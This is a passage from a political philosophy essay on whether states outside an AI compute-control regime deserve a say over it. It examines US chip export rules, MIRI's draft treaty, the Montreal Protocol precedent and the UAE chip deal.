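The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. The original text, in UNEP's *Article 4*, required each party to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from states outside the protocol and to discourage exports to them of the technology to make and use those chemicals. A later amendment, included in UNEP's consolidated version, required all parties to ban exports of the main CFCs to outside states from 1993.

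All these duties fall on the parties. South Korea, by then a party, reported exporting 37 tonnes of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a substitute for CFCs, in 2008 and 18.2 tonnes in 2009 to a state that had not accepted the relevant amendment. The decision published by UNEP found South Korea in non-compliance, and South Korea undertook not to authorise such exports again. The buyer had not breached the protocol, though it stood to lose its supplier.

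The parties also gave exporters a reason to recruit their customers. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that the protocol defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, countries could no longer deduct exports to outsiders. If a country made 100 tonnes of a chemical, imported none and sold 20 tonnes to an outsider, its recorded consumption was now 100 tonnes instead of 80. If its limit was 80, it would have had to cut production, find another buyer or persuade its customer to join.

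Outsiders lost access to both suppliers and export markets. Many were developing countries, which according to the OECD had taken little part in the early negotiations. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records India's representative saying that the original text had discriminated against developing countries. Another government that had not joined complained that its consumption per head placed it awkwardly between the protocol's rules for rich countries and those for poor ones.

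They could say so because the parties had let them attend. Fifty-four parties and 42 non-party states attended the London meeting that produced this report, and eleven of the non-parties made general statements. Three non-parties had also joined informal consultations on the amendments in March, according to UNEP's *Report Of The First Session Of The Third Meeting*. Non-parties had no vote but a good deal of bargaining power. The head of the UN Environment Programme told the London meeting that two of the countries still outside contained more than a third of the world's population. Margaret Thatcher, Britain's prime minister, offered at least $9 million to help developing countries comply, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

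The amended protocol included a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, and developing countries held seven of the fourteen seats on the fund's first executive committee. India's representative said the new text met many of India's concerns and that she would recommend it to her government. China's representative said he would recommend ratification. Pfluger's *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2010) attributes the protocol's success to these negotiations over money and technology. The trade bans may have helped too, but their effect is hard to separate from the fund's. India and China were both parties by November 1992, and UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* (1992) records that the meeting elected India's environment minister as its president.

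A state could also avoid the trade bans without joining. Under paragraph 8 of Article 4, the parties may permit trade with an outsider if they find that it fully complies with the protocol's controls and has submitted data to prove it. UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* lists related decisions in which the parties considered Colombia under this paragraph, and later Belgium, Poland and Portugal in connection with an amendment that those three had not yet accepted. An outsider that uses this route follows rules it had no vote on, and the parties judge its compliance.

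India's invitation was more valuable than an exemption, but it worked partly because the parties could not save the ozone layer if a country of India's size built its own CFC industry. An outside state with 10,000 chips and little prospect of making more has much less bargaining power, although its claim under the all-subjected principle would be just as good.

Joining also brought duties that an outsider could avoid. Under the text as amended in London, the parties can tighten limits on already controlled chemicals by a two-thirds vote, if it includes a majority of the developing-country parties voting and a majority of the others voting. Such a change binds every party six months later, including those that voted against it. The OECD reports that in practice the parties decided these changes by consensus.

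## How AI controls restrict countries outside the group that sets them

The nuclear suppliers and the parties to the ozone treaty had each agreed on common rules, but no treaty in force in December 2026 appears to cap the training of advanced AI. One detailed proposal for such a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but they concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. The controls that already restrict other countries' AI programmes are national laws, chiefly American and Chinese.

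### American licences for foreign sales

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its first broad controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Anyone supplying such a chip to a company based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, most importantly China, now needs a licence. This applies to re-exports between foreign countries and to transfers within a foreign country. A dealer in Kuala Lumpur therefore needs a US licence to sell a chip to a Chinese company in the same city.

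The requirement combines (a) and (b). Nvidia, the American firm that designs most AI chips, has the duty under (a), and its managers can usually vote for the legislature that authorised it. The dealer in Kuala Lumpur has the same duty but cannot vote for that legislature. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, someone who wilfully breaks these rules can go to prison for up to twenty years. A dealer who never travels to the United States may not fear prison, but the Bureau can also put his firm on its Entity List, which makes it hard for the firm to buy American technology.

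The foreign direct product rule extends American licensing to goods made abroad. A chip from a Taiwanese factory can fall under it if the factory relies on certain American technology or software. Nearly all advanced AI chips come from such factories, since Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, according to Scher and colleagues. The Bureau widened the rule in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), and the version for advanced chips still covers destinations worldwide. A buyer that the United States refuses therefore can't simply turn to a manufacturer elsewhere. On the republican view, a supplier's power depends on the buyer's alternatives, and this rule removes most of them.

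The Bureau can also loosen its controls. In January 2026, it ended its presumption that it would refuse licences for certain chips going to China and Macau, and said it would consider each application separately (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The conditions include that an outside laboratory tests every shipment and that shipments of a product to China and Macau do not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). If American customers take 200,000 of a certain chip, Chinese customers can have at most 100,000, and if American demand halves, so does the Chinese limit. Chinese buyers have no influence over the limit or the demand that determines it.

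### Renting chips instead of buying them

A company that cannot buy chips may be able to rent time on chips in somebody else's data centre. The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to prevent this. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant amount of computing to companies based in Macau or the embargoed countries. (The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout, following a presidential order, so the phrase does not have MIRI's meaning.)

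The law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing capacity. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores 15,824, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s.

The duty can fall on people who had no part in the original sale. For example, a data centre in Malaysia that buys chips to serve local banks needs an American licence if it later takes on large Chinese customers, even if it bought the chips second-hand. A data centre that was already serving such customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Its owners invested before the rule existed, so the nuisance-law argument that newcomers have a weaker complaint doesn't count against them. The Bureau might reply that some of the earlier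 arrangements were already unlawful, though Morrison Foerster consider its assertions on this point contestable.

The rule also adds a general licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. A Malaysian company building a data centre in Malaysia may therefore have to wait for a licence that an American competitor there doesn't need. India complained about the nuclear suppliers mostly because of unequal treatment, and Malaysia could make a similar complaint.

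Most of the rule concerns firms, but the Bureau also warns governments. It will watch for "countries that tolerate evasion" and may respond with restrictions on their exports to the United States, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the American export control system. This resembles (d), except that the United States wants these governments to police companies on their own territory, not to limit their own training. The warning places no legal duty on Malaysia, but it could still amount to coercion, because the United States has announced what it may do and presumably hopes to deter governments from tolerating evasion. On Abizadeh's account, however, import restrictions, like a tariff under (d), coerce a country only if they damage its options enough. That depends on how much the country sells to Americans and how many chips it needs from them.

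The Bureau is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and a Malaysian operator can presumably submit one. This is a form of consultation, but the rule took effect two months before the deadline, and the Bureau does not have to adopt anyone's suggestions.

### A rule that nobody enforced

The Bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, would have gone much further. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, just before leaving office. It set a worldwide licence requirement, with exceptions that divided countries into three tiers. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, one exception let 18 allies and partners buy advanced chips without individual approval. Another let limited amounts of computing power go to any country not under an arms embargo. Embargoed countries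 got neither. Most countries were in the middle tier, so the rule could have limited the AI industries even of countries on good terms with Washington.

Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The protests may have contributed to that decision, although a new administration might well have dropped its predecessor's policy anyway. The Bureau did not formally withdraw the rule until November 2026, and Morrison Foerster reports that in the meantime it was unclear which parts were still valid.

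During those eighteen months, nobody had reason to believe that the United States would punish a breach of the diffusion rule, so the rule threatened no one and, on the coercion view, subjected no one. The duty view gives a less certain answer. By the reasoning that Goodin and Arrhenius apply to the Obama administration's immigration policy, a dealer in the middle tier remained subject to the rule. But the immigration policy suspended enforcement of a law that Congress had left in place, whereas the agency that wrote the diffusion rule had said it would replace it, so a dealer could reasonably have wondered whether he had any duty to comply.

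### Chips that report where they are

Congress is considering something closer to (c). The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to make it possible to check where their chips are. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent to or within a foreign country. The mechanism must help officials find out whether someone has diverted a chip illegally. It could be a regular inspection, a company declaration or a signal from the chip. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the chips first.

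The bill is not yet law. Supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), relaying Politico, reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip measures on 3 December. The semiconductor industry's trade association has called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the MIT Technology Review interview in which he said this.

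A chip that reports its position still works, so the bill would take less from an outside state than the lock in (c) does. A state with smuggled chips would mainly lose the ability to use them in secret. Other buyers might gain. A Chinese-language report by Sputnik (2026), the Russian state news agency, describes a letter in which three firms developing tracking technology argue that better verification would speed up export approvals and open new markets. The firms have an interest in saying so, but their argument makes sense. If the United States refuses a licence only because it fears smuggling, a reliable tracker removes the reason to refuse.

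### When Americans are the outsiders

China has similarly used its control of rare earths, a group of metals found in high-performance magnets. The metals are not specific to AI, but the AI industry uses a lot of machinery that contains them, and China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply. In October 2025 it announced its broadest controls so far. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that they were China's first to cover products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, as the United States had long done with semiconductors. A German manufacturer could have needed Beijing's permission to sell its own magnets to an American customer.

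China suspended these measures for a year after talks with the United States. Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists six suspended notices, which also cover some battery materials and very hard materials such as industrial diamonds. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it by two months. Its April 2025 licensing rules for seven other rare earths remain in force.

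While the suspension lasts, the October notices require nothing of the German manufacturer, so on the duty view the manufacturer has no claim to a say in them. A republican would disagree, because China can let the suspension lapse in January, and a manufacturer that knows this has a reason to stay on good terms with Beijing in the meantime. If the United States may regulate what a Malaysian data centre does with American chips, defenders of the American rules cannot easily explain why China may not regulate what a German factory does with Chinese metals.

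| Control | Who has the duty | Penalty | What other countries lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip licensing (in force) | Sellers of chips, including foreign resellers | Prison, fines or the Entity List | Direct purchases and much of the second-hand market |
| Foreign direct product rule (in force) | Manufacturers and sellers outside the United States | The same | Suppliers in third countries |
| Remote-access rule (in force) | Exporters and data centres | The same, or future export restrictions | Large amounts of rented computing |
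| AI diffusion rule (withdrawn) | Sellers worldwide | None in practice | Nothing in practice; it would have limited most countries' purchases |
| Chip Security Act (a bill) | Exporters, once Commerce makes the rules | Presumably the same as for other export rules | Secret use of smuggled chips |
| China's rules of October 2025 (suspended) | Exporters of listed goods, including some foreign firms | Fines under Chinese law | Chinese rare earths and some goods made with them |

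No government appears in the second column. On the duty view, a state could therefore claim a say over one of these controls only on behalf of its firms, or because it owned one of those firms.

### What MIRI's treaty would do to a state that stayed out

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China found a coalition that other countries could join. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform, and monitor runs above 10²². Under the draft's assumptions about speed, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. If the outside state's 10,000 chips were H100s, they would reach it in about 28 hours. With H100s, the hypothetical cap of 100,000 chips for 30 days would allow more than 250 times as much computation as that limit.

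*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, also proposed that its parties observe a moratorium above a computing limit. MIRI's draft covers non-member states in much more detail. Members would normally refuse to sell these states AI chips or the equipment to make such chips. Even ordinary processors would need authorisation if made with a process at least as advanced as 28 nanometres, a standard from the early 2010s. Non-members could still rent AI chips in member countries under supervision, though the coalition could end this too. The draft would also ban imports of AI services developed in non-member countries and restrict those countries' access to raw materials for the AI supply chain.

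These measures are like (a), and treaty law allows them. Article XII of the draft goes beyond members' control of their own goods and authorises "Protective Actions" against any state, member or not, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence "in violation of" the agreement. These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, members would have to try measures such as sanctions first. They would also have to keep the action proportionate, explain it publicly, and stop once the threat had gone.

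An outside state cannot violate an agreement that does not bind it, so "in violation of" is either careless drafting or a claim to authority over states that never joined. Scher and colleagues could drop the phrase and rely on self-defence, which they also invoke. Someone who stops a neighbour from lighting a fire in a dry forest does not have to claim a right to govern him. But Article 51 of the UN Charter, which they cite, mentions self-defence only in response to an armed attack, and it would take a lot of argument to show that a training run is one.

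The draft's definitions make the self-defence argument even harder to make. A run that exceeds the limits without the coalition's authorisation "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. An outside state that trained a large model for weather forecasting would therefore have to overcome a presumption that it was building something that could kill everyone, because it had exceeded limits set by other states. In urgent cases, the head of the coalition's technical body could also lower the limits immediately for thirty days, so a run that was within the limits when it started could exceed them before it finished.

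Under the draft agreement, the coalition's Executive Council would review every Protective Action, and members could complain about misuse. Article XI does not give that right to a state whose data centre members have destroyed. That state could go to the UN Security Council, where both of the coalition's founding members have a veto.

### What it would get by joining

Under MIRI's draft, members could seldom truthfully tell an outsider that joining would have given it a vote. The Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. It would appoint the head of the technical body, and it could veto that body's decisions and amend the agreement for everyone. An ordinary member could recommend amendments, raise concerns, request inspections and attend a review conference every three years. It would also have a representative in the division that classifies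 dangerous research, but it would have no vote on the training limit. To train a model above the lower threshold, it would need written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors.

On the duty view, a state that joined would have a much stronger claim to a say, because it would then have duties, but it would still have no vote. The ozone treaty gave its developing-country parties more say, since together they could block a tighter limit. Scher and colleagues defend their arrangement on the practical grounds that a small council can act quickly and that the agreement will fail unless the two leading AI powers accept it. They expect the Council to add states with significant power or with leverage over AI development. That might well make the treaty effective, but it gives a say to states that can obstruct the treaty, whether or not they are the ones most subject to its rules.

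The most important material benefit of joining would be a presumption that the coalition will approve purchases of AI chips. MIRI suggests giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters and offering poorer countries technical help and money towards their costs, much as the ozone fund does. Members would have to put every group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s under supervision. To leave, a member would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable all such clusters and any advanced chip-making equipment. If the outside state joined with its 10,000 chips and later left, it might keep hardly any of them.

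A government that believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone might gladly accept all these restrictions. Under MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the first members would try to persuade the holdouts. But the draft also provides for states that remain unpersuaded, and they may disagree about the danger itself.

### How much computing the controls take away

Measuring how much chip controls restrict a country means comparing its computing power with what it would have had without them. That hypothetical level is the first of the baselines that philosophers use to identify coercion, and nobody can observe it directly. The available figures are partial, and most are about China.

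One way to judge the controls' effect is to compare when companies in different countries reach the same level of performance. Scher and colleagues used such a comparison by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, to estimate in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped advancing. If the controls were meant to keep China years behind, they had not done so. But the gap might have been smaller without them. Chinese companies might also have lagged for other reasons, such as a later start.

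The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train and was near the state of the art in August 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. By then developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations each, over three times DeepSeek-V3's total. This suggests that a shortage of chips limits what a company can build less than one might expect, because engineers find ways to economise. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, the outside state would need about 33 days, instead of 300, to match what a training run at the cap achieves today, though the members would have advanced too.

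Rented chips weaken the controls further. The remote-access rule lets a data centre provide Chinese companies with the equivalent of about 758 H100s without a licence. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, which they call optimistic, that could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in about 46 days. Nobody seems to know how much computing Chinese companies were renting before the rule. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026), the Bureau gave no figure when it announced the rule.

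Smuggling is harder to measure because the people who know most about it have reason to keep quiet. Sputnik reports that in March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with illegally sending $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China. At the 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s, that sum would buy about 80,000 H100s. The real number of chips was probably lower because servers contain other expensive parts. Prosecutors also still have to prove their case. Even so, this one alleged scheme could have supplied most of what the outside state wants.

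China also makes its own AI chips. Scher and colleagues call some of them notable, while MIRI thinks progress is slow because the supply chain is so complex. When buyers can replace American chips with Chinese ones, the American controls constrain them less, so Washington has less power over them.

Better figures would still not settle whether a country is legally subject to the controls. Suppose researchers established that a country had 90 per cent fewer chips than it would otherwise have had, as the outside state does under (a). The figure would be the same if an earthquake had destroyed the factories or if the Security Council had ordered the country not to buy more chips, but only the Council's order would give the country a duty. The dealer in Kuala Lumpur has a duty under American law even if no Chinese company has ever asked him for a chip, and his obedience would not affect any measure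 of computing power.

The numbers matter more on the coercion and republican views. They are relevant to Zimmerman's test because a state that makes plenty of its own chips loses less by defying a threat to cut off supplies. A republican would ask how many chips the country could still get if the United States refused every licence tomorrow, and would count smuggled chips only if they expected the smuggling to continue.

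## When an outside government accepts the conditions

A country denied chips by the controls may be able to get them by agreeing to the suppliers' conditions. Suppose the members of the AI regime offer the outside state the other 90,000 chips if it writes their training cap into its own law, and it does so. Its laboratories now have a legal duty to obey a limit that foreigners chose. On the duty view, this should give the state a claim to a say over the cap. The members will answer that it has no such claim because it chose to take on the duty. If they are right, the state can never get a claim this way, because it has no duty until it accepts the cap, and accepting the cap counts as consent.

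### A borrowed traffic law

Andrić gives an example that supports the members. Bureaucracia has a detailed traffic law. Its neighbour Lazyland admires this law and, to save time and money, passes a short statute making it valid in Lazyland. Later the Bureaucracians consider a speed limit for their highways. It would automatically apply in Lazyland too, where people strongly oppose it and would like to vote against it.

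The speed limit would legally bind the Lazylanders, so the duty view gives them a vote in Bureaucracia. Andrić thinks this is wrong, because the Bureaucracians are governing themselves and "do not presume to govern the Lazylanders", who come under the speed limit only because they decided to copy whatever Bureaucracia does. He compares the Lazylanders to a man who copies all of another man's decisions. The man being copied doesn't have to ask which colour his imitator would prefer when he chooses between a red hat and a blue one. One could add that if copying a law were enough to earn a vote, any country could give itself a vote in a foreign parliament by adopting that parliament's statutes.

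A defender of the duty view might say that only Lazyland's own statute binds people there, and that judges consult Bureaucracia's law just to find out what the statute requires. Andrić replies that no lawyer in Lazyland would see it that way. Asked whether Bureaucracia's speed limit was binding there, a lawyer would say that of course it was, because Lazyland's statute made it so.

Another objection is that someone who drives too fast in Lazyland seems to break only one rule, but if both laws bind her, she must break two. Andrić is willing to say that she breaks two, since many legal norms are not commands and she may have disobeyed only one command. Alternatively, each law might supply half of a single command, with Bureaucracia's law specifying what drivers must do and Lazyland's specifying which drivers must do it.

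The defender could also restrict the principle to decisions that bind people directly, since Bureaucracia's decision binds Lazylanders only through their own statute. But a judge's sentence also binds a convict only through the law that empowers the judge, and democrats still think the sentence needs the people's authority. In a democracy, a chain of authorisation connects the judge to the voters. Andrić doubts that the Lazylanders authorised the Bureaucracians in the same way when they passed their statute, because it assigns the Bureaucracians no powers or duties and Lazyland cannot hold them responsible for what they do. The Bureaucracians would also be making new law for Lazyland rather than applying existing law as a judge does, and a democracy requires elected representatives to make new law.

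This last reply raises a problem, because if nobody authorised the Bureaucracians to make law for Lazyland, Lazylanders live under rules made by people they did not choose. Andrić accepts that they may have lost some democracy, but he calls the loss "self-imposed" and says they can end it by repealing their statute. He also thinks they should have a vote on the statute. His answer therefore depends heavily on whether they really can repeal it.

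### Foreign police

The coercion view, as Andrić formulates it, gives people a vote on a decision if the state that implements the decision exposes them to coercion. This view gives a better result in the original example, at least if we assume that a state implements only its own decisions. Lazyland's police fine drivers in Lazyland, but Bureaucracia set the speed limit and has no police there. Lazylanders therefore get no vote on the limit.

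Andrić then supposes that the two countries agree to let Bureaucracian officers patrol Lazyland's highways and fine anyone who breaks Bureaucracia's traffic law. Bureaucracia now both makes the law and fines people under it, so on the coercion view the Lazylanders get a vote. Andrić's verdict stays the same, because the officers are in Lazyland only by its agreement.

Andrić rejects the objection that the officers are really implementing Lazyland's statute, without which the traffic law would have no force in Lazyland. Andrić replies that Bureaucracia's traffic law has no force in Bureaucracia without that country's constitution either. By the same reasoning, police in Bureaucracia would be implementing only the constitution, and Bureaucracians would have no claim to a vote on their own speed limit.

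Another solution is to count only long-term subjection. On Erman's version of the principle, people should have a say if a body's laws apply to them "systematically and over time". Only one of Bureaucracia's laws applies to the Lazylanders, so they would get no vote. Andrić thinks this is the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose Lazyland passes no statute and signs no agreement, and Bureaucracia declares its traffic law valid there and sends the police. Erman's test would still give the Lazylanders no vote, because they would be under only one foreign law, even though Bureaucracia would now clearly be governing them.

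Andrić concludes that both versions of the principle fail, but leaves open that someone could find a better one. A defender could add an exception for rules that people have freely chosen to live under and can freely drop. The exception would cover Lazyland, where repeal would require only the work of writing a traffic code. It is less clear that it would cover a country that accepts the conditions because it needs chips.

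### Chips for the United Arab Emirates

In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) signed an AI agreement with the Trump administration, accepting American conditions in return for chips. Its ties to China had limited its access to chips under President Biden, according to Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) lists the UAE's main promises, which were to bring its national security regulations further into line with American ones, prevent the diversion of American technology, and invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own.

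The Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* describes a planned 5-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi, starting with 1 gigawatt. If the UAE completes the cluster, it will have to support at least another 5 gigawatts in the United States. Sources told Reuters that the UAE might be allowed to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. With that many chips, the hypothetical outside state could reach the members' cap in six days.

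The Bureau of Industry and Security changed its regulations to match in July 2026. The new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), moved the UAE into a favoured group of countries. The Bureau was not enforcing its AI chip licence requirement against other countries in that group, but it kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted particular buyers.

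| Buyer in the UAE | Terms for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies | No licence needed |
| G42 and Core42, two Emirati AI companies | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries | No licence needed, and no end date |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | A licence, unless Washington adds them to the list |

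To keep their approval after April, G42 and Core42 must either become American companies or reapply. The US Secretary of Commerce decides on applications to join the list after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The test is whether approval serves American security and foreign policy. The Bureau also keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to monitor trade. The rule took effect without a public comment period.

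The UAE's position partly resembles Lazyland's, since the UAE is aligning its regulations with foreign ones and working with a foreign official on its territory. But Bureaucracia wrote its traffic law for its own roads, whereas the American rule is about the UAE and lists which buyers there may have chips without a licence. The United States could answer that it is only deciding where American technology goes, but it is deciding this for one particular country, on conditions that extend to that country's own regulations.

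The UAE had some influence over the terms. Abu Dhabi lobbied for the change for years, and Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reports that no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, has the same status. The Emirati side is pleased with the result, which UAE Preferred's *UAE Perspectives* attributes to the country's record as a "trusted custodian of sensitive technology". In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) find it unclear what the United States got in return. The UAE did reaffirm its promise of matching investments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

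### When refusing is expensive

Suppose Bureaucracia refines the only fuel that Lazyland's cars can use, and sells it only to countries that have adopted its traffic law. Lazyland can still repeal the statute that adopted this law, but then nobody there can drive. Whether Bureaucracia is making a threat or an offer depends on the baseline used for comparison. Either way, it would be strange to tell the Lazylanders that they imposed this loss of democracy on themselves and can end it whenever they like.

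It still seems wrong to give them a vote on how fast people may drive in Bureaucracia. They can object to the condition on fuel, which Bureaucracia imposed on other countries without asking them. Their dependence on the fuel therefore gives them a claim over the condition, but not over the law they copied to meet it. Similarly, Emiratis have no claim to vote on the security regulations that the United States applies at home, even if their government copies every one of them. They have a much better claim to a say over the conditions for getting chips. A readout in UAE Preferred's *US-UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership* describes alignment on export controls and investment screening as "needed to unlock" chip exports, so the UAE aligned with the United States at least partly in exchange for the chips.

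*Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime* (Christiano 2015) explains why accepting a condition often does not remove a claim over it. Christiano regards consent as the main basis of legitimate international law because it gives each state a voice in the arrangements that bind it and lets it protect its interests. Consent can do this only if the negotiations are fair, which for Christiano rules out force, fraud and the pressure that comes from great inequalities of economic or military power. Many people have complained that rich countries used such pressure on poorer ones in the talks that created the WTO. The international lawyer Samantha Besson similarly holds that a state's consent must be free, fair and informed. The Emirati public could hardly have been informed in May 2025, because the Trump administration had not yet disclosed, or perhaps even settled, crucial details of its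 Gulf deals, as Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* noted.

Applied strictly, Christiano's standard would cast doubt on many treaties, because large and small countries seldom bargain as equals. He admits that his account is incomplete. It may be more practical to ask how much a state would have lost by refusing and whether it could change the terms. The UAE had a ten-year, $1.4 trillion investment programme in the United States to bargain with, and it apparently bargained well. A poor country that needed chips just as badly could only have accepted or refused the terms, so its acceptance would show much less about what it was willing to live under.

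Acceptance may also count for less over time. Lazyland adopted Bureaucracia's traffic law together with any future amendments. Similarly, an outside state that accepts whatever cap the members set might see them halve it a year later, when it may already have filled its data centres with the members' chips and come to rely on new supplies. The UAE could have walked away fairly easily before anyone started to build in Abu Dhabi, but it will find a new American condition much harder to refuse once the cluster is running. The April 2027 deadline gives Washington an early opportunity to impose one.

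### Whose acceptance, and whose claim

Andrić's Lazylanders adopted the foreign law by a democratic decision. In the UAE, hereditary rulers run the government and most residents are foreign nationals, so those who accepted the American conditions were not accountable to the people the conditions will affect.

Christiano bases international legitimacy on the consent of states because nothing else makes large political bodies directly accountable to ordinary people. This reason applies only to accountable states, so he requires that a consenting state be highly representative of its people. He has also considered making international institutions themselves democratic, but according to Álvarez's (2016) summary of an earlier essay, he thought a fair association of democratic states was the best feasible option. Pettit's view supports a similar conclusion. If the freedom of states matters for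 the sake of the people in them, a ruler's signature protects those people only as far as they control the ruler.

When a government is unelected, the claim to a say in an AI regime is better understood as belonging to the residents. A dictator cannot give it up for them, and the regime's members do not satisfy it by giving him a vote. The alternative is to hold that an unelected government's acceptance counts for nothing. But then its objections should count for nothing as well, and the members could ignore any complaint from a dictatorship, however hard their controls hit the people who live there.

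*Individual rights and the democratic boundary problem* (Cabrera, 2014) reviews several proposals for giving residents a direct say, including an elected world parliament that would sit alongside the UN General Assembly. Mathias Koenig-Archibugi has suggested that outsiders should elect a share of each country's national representatives, with the share depending on the size of its economy. He puts the share for the United States at about 27 per cent, or 117 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives. Because his formula reflects a country's effects on outsiders, it belongs with the all-affected principle. A version for the all-subjected principle would have to reflect how many of the country's rules applied to outsiders, which would give most foreigners a far smaller share.

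People in so many countries may not be able to form a single demos. In 2010, Koenig-Archibugi and Christian List argued, roughly, that people can be a demos if democratic institutions could organise them to act as one agent, whether or not they already share a culture or identity. That may be easier for a narrow subject such as AI chips than for government as a whole, since the group would only have to make consistent decisions about chips.

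Whether governments or residents vote also affects how much influence an outsider gets. Suppose the regime has nine members with a billion residents between them, and the outside state has ten million. If governments vote, the outside state has one vote in ten. If residents vote, its people have about one in a hundred. Cabrera objects to the usual arguments for votes across borders mainly because a vote does little for the autonomy of people who always lose. He values participation chiefly because it helps protect rights, and wants it combined with constitutional guarantees and legal ways to challenge decisions. For ten million people among a billion, a right to appeal against the members' decisions might well be worth more than the vote.

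Holding the vote would be difficult too. A government that allows no free elections at home is unlikely to allow a free vote on foreign chip policy. The members could instead invite comments from abroad before they change a rule, though they would be free to ignore those comments.

### A vote on everything, a vote on some rules, or fewer rules

An outside state with a valid claim might ask for a vote on the whole regime, for a vote only on the rules that reach it, or for the members to withdraw those rules. (Votes weighted by what each party has at stake, and a duty to justify decisions to outsiders in place of giving them a vote, are different proposals.)

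The principle does not support giving an outside state a vote on the whole regime. Andrić imagines a federation that passes a law exempting one of its member states. He thinks the citizens of that state should have no vote on the law, since they would be making rules for other people without having to live by them. By the same reasoning, an outside state should not vote on rules that apply only among the agreement's members.

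A vote limited to the rules that reach outsiders fits the principle best, but it may be worth little in practice. The members' rules depend on one another, and outsiders with a say over the resale ban in (b) would still have no say over the cap it supports. Miller argues more generally that democracies treat people as equals partly by making many decisions over time, so that those who lose one vote can expect to win others. Someone who votes on a single rule and loses has no later votes to make up for it. Miller also warns that bringing in a new group can backfire if the existing majority hardens its position in response.

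The members could instead withdraw the rules that reach outsiders. Critics object that the duty view would give foreigners everywhere a vote on laws with universal jurisdiction, and Andrić answers that states can refrain from making such laws. Miller gives similar advice, with an exception for self-defence, such as stopping an imminent terrorist attack. He thinks states should control cross-border crime through reciprocal agreements. In (b), the members could repeal their worldwide ban on resale and ask other countries to pass their own bans. A trading company in one of those countries would then have a duty under a law passed by its own legislature, which it may have helped to elect.

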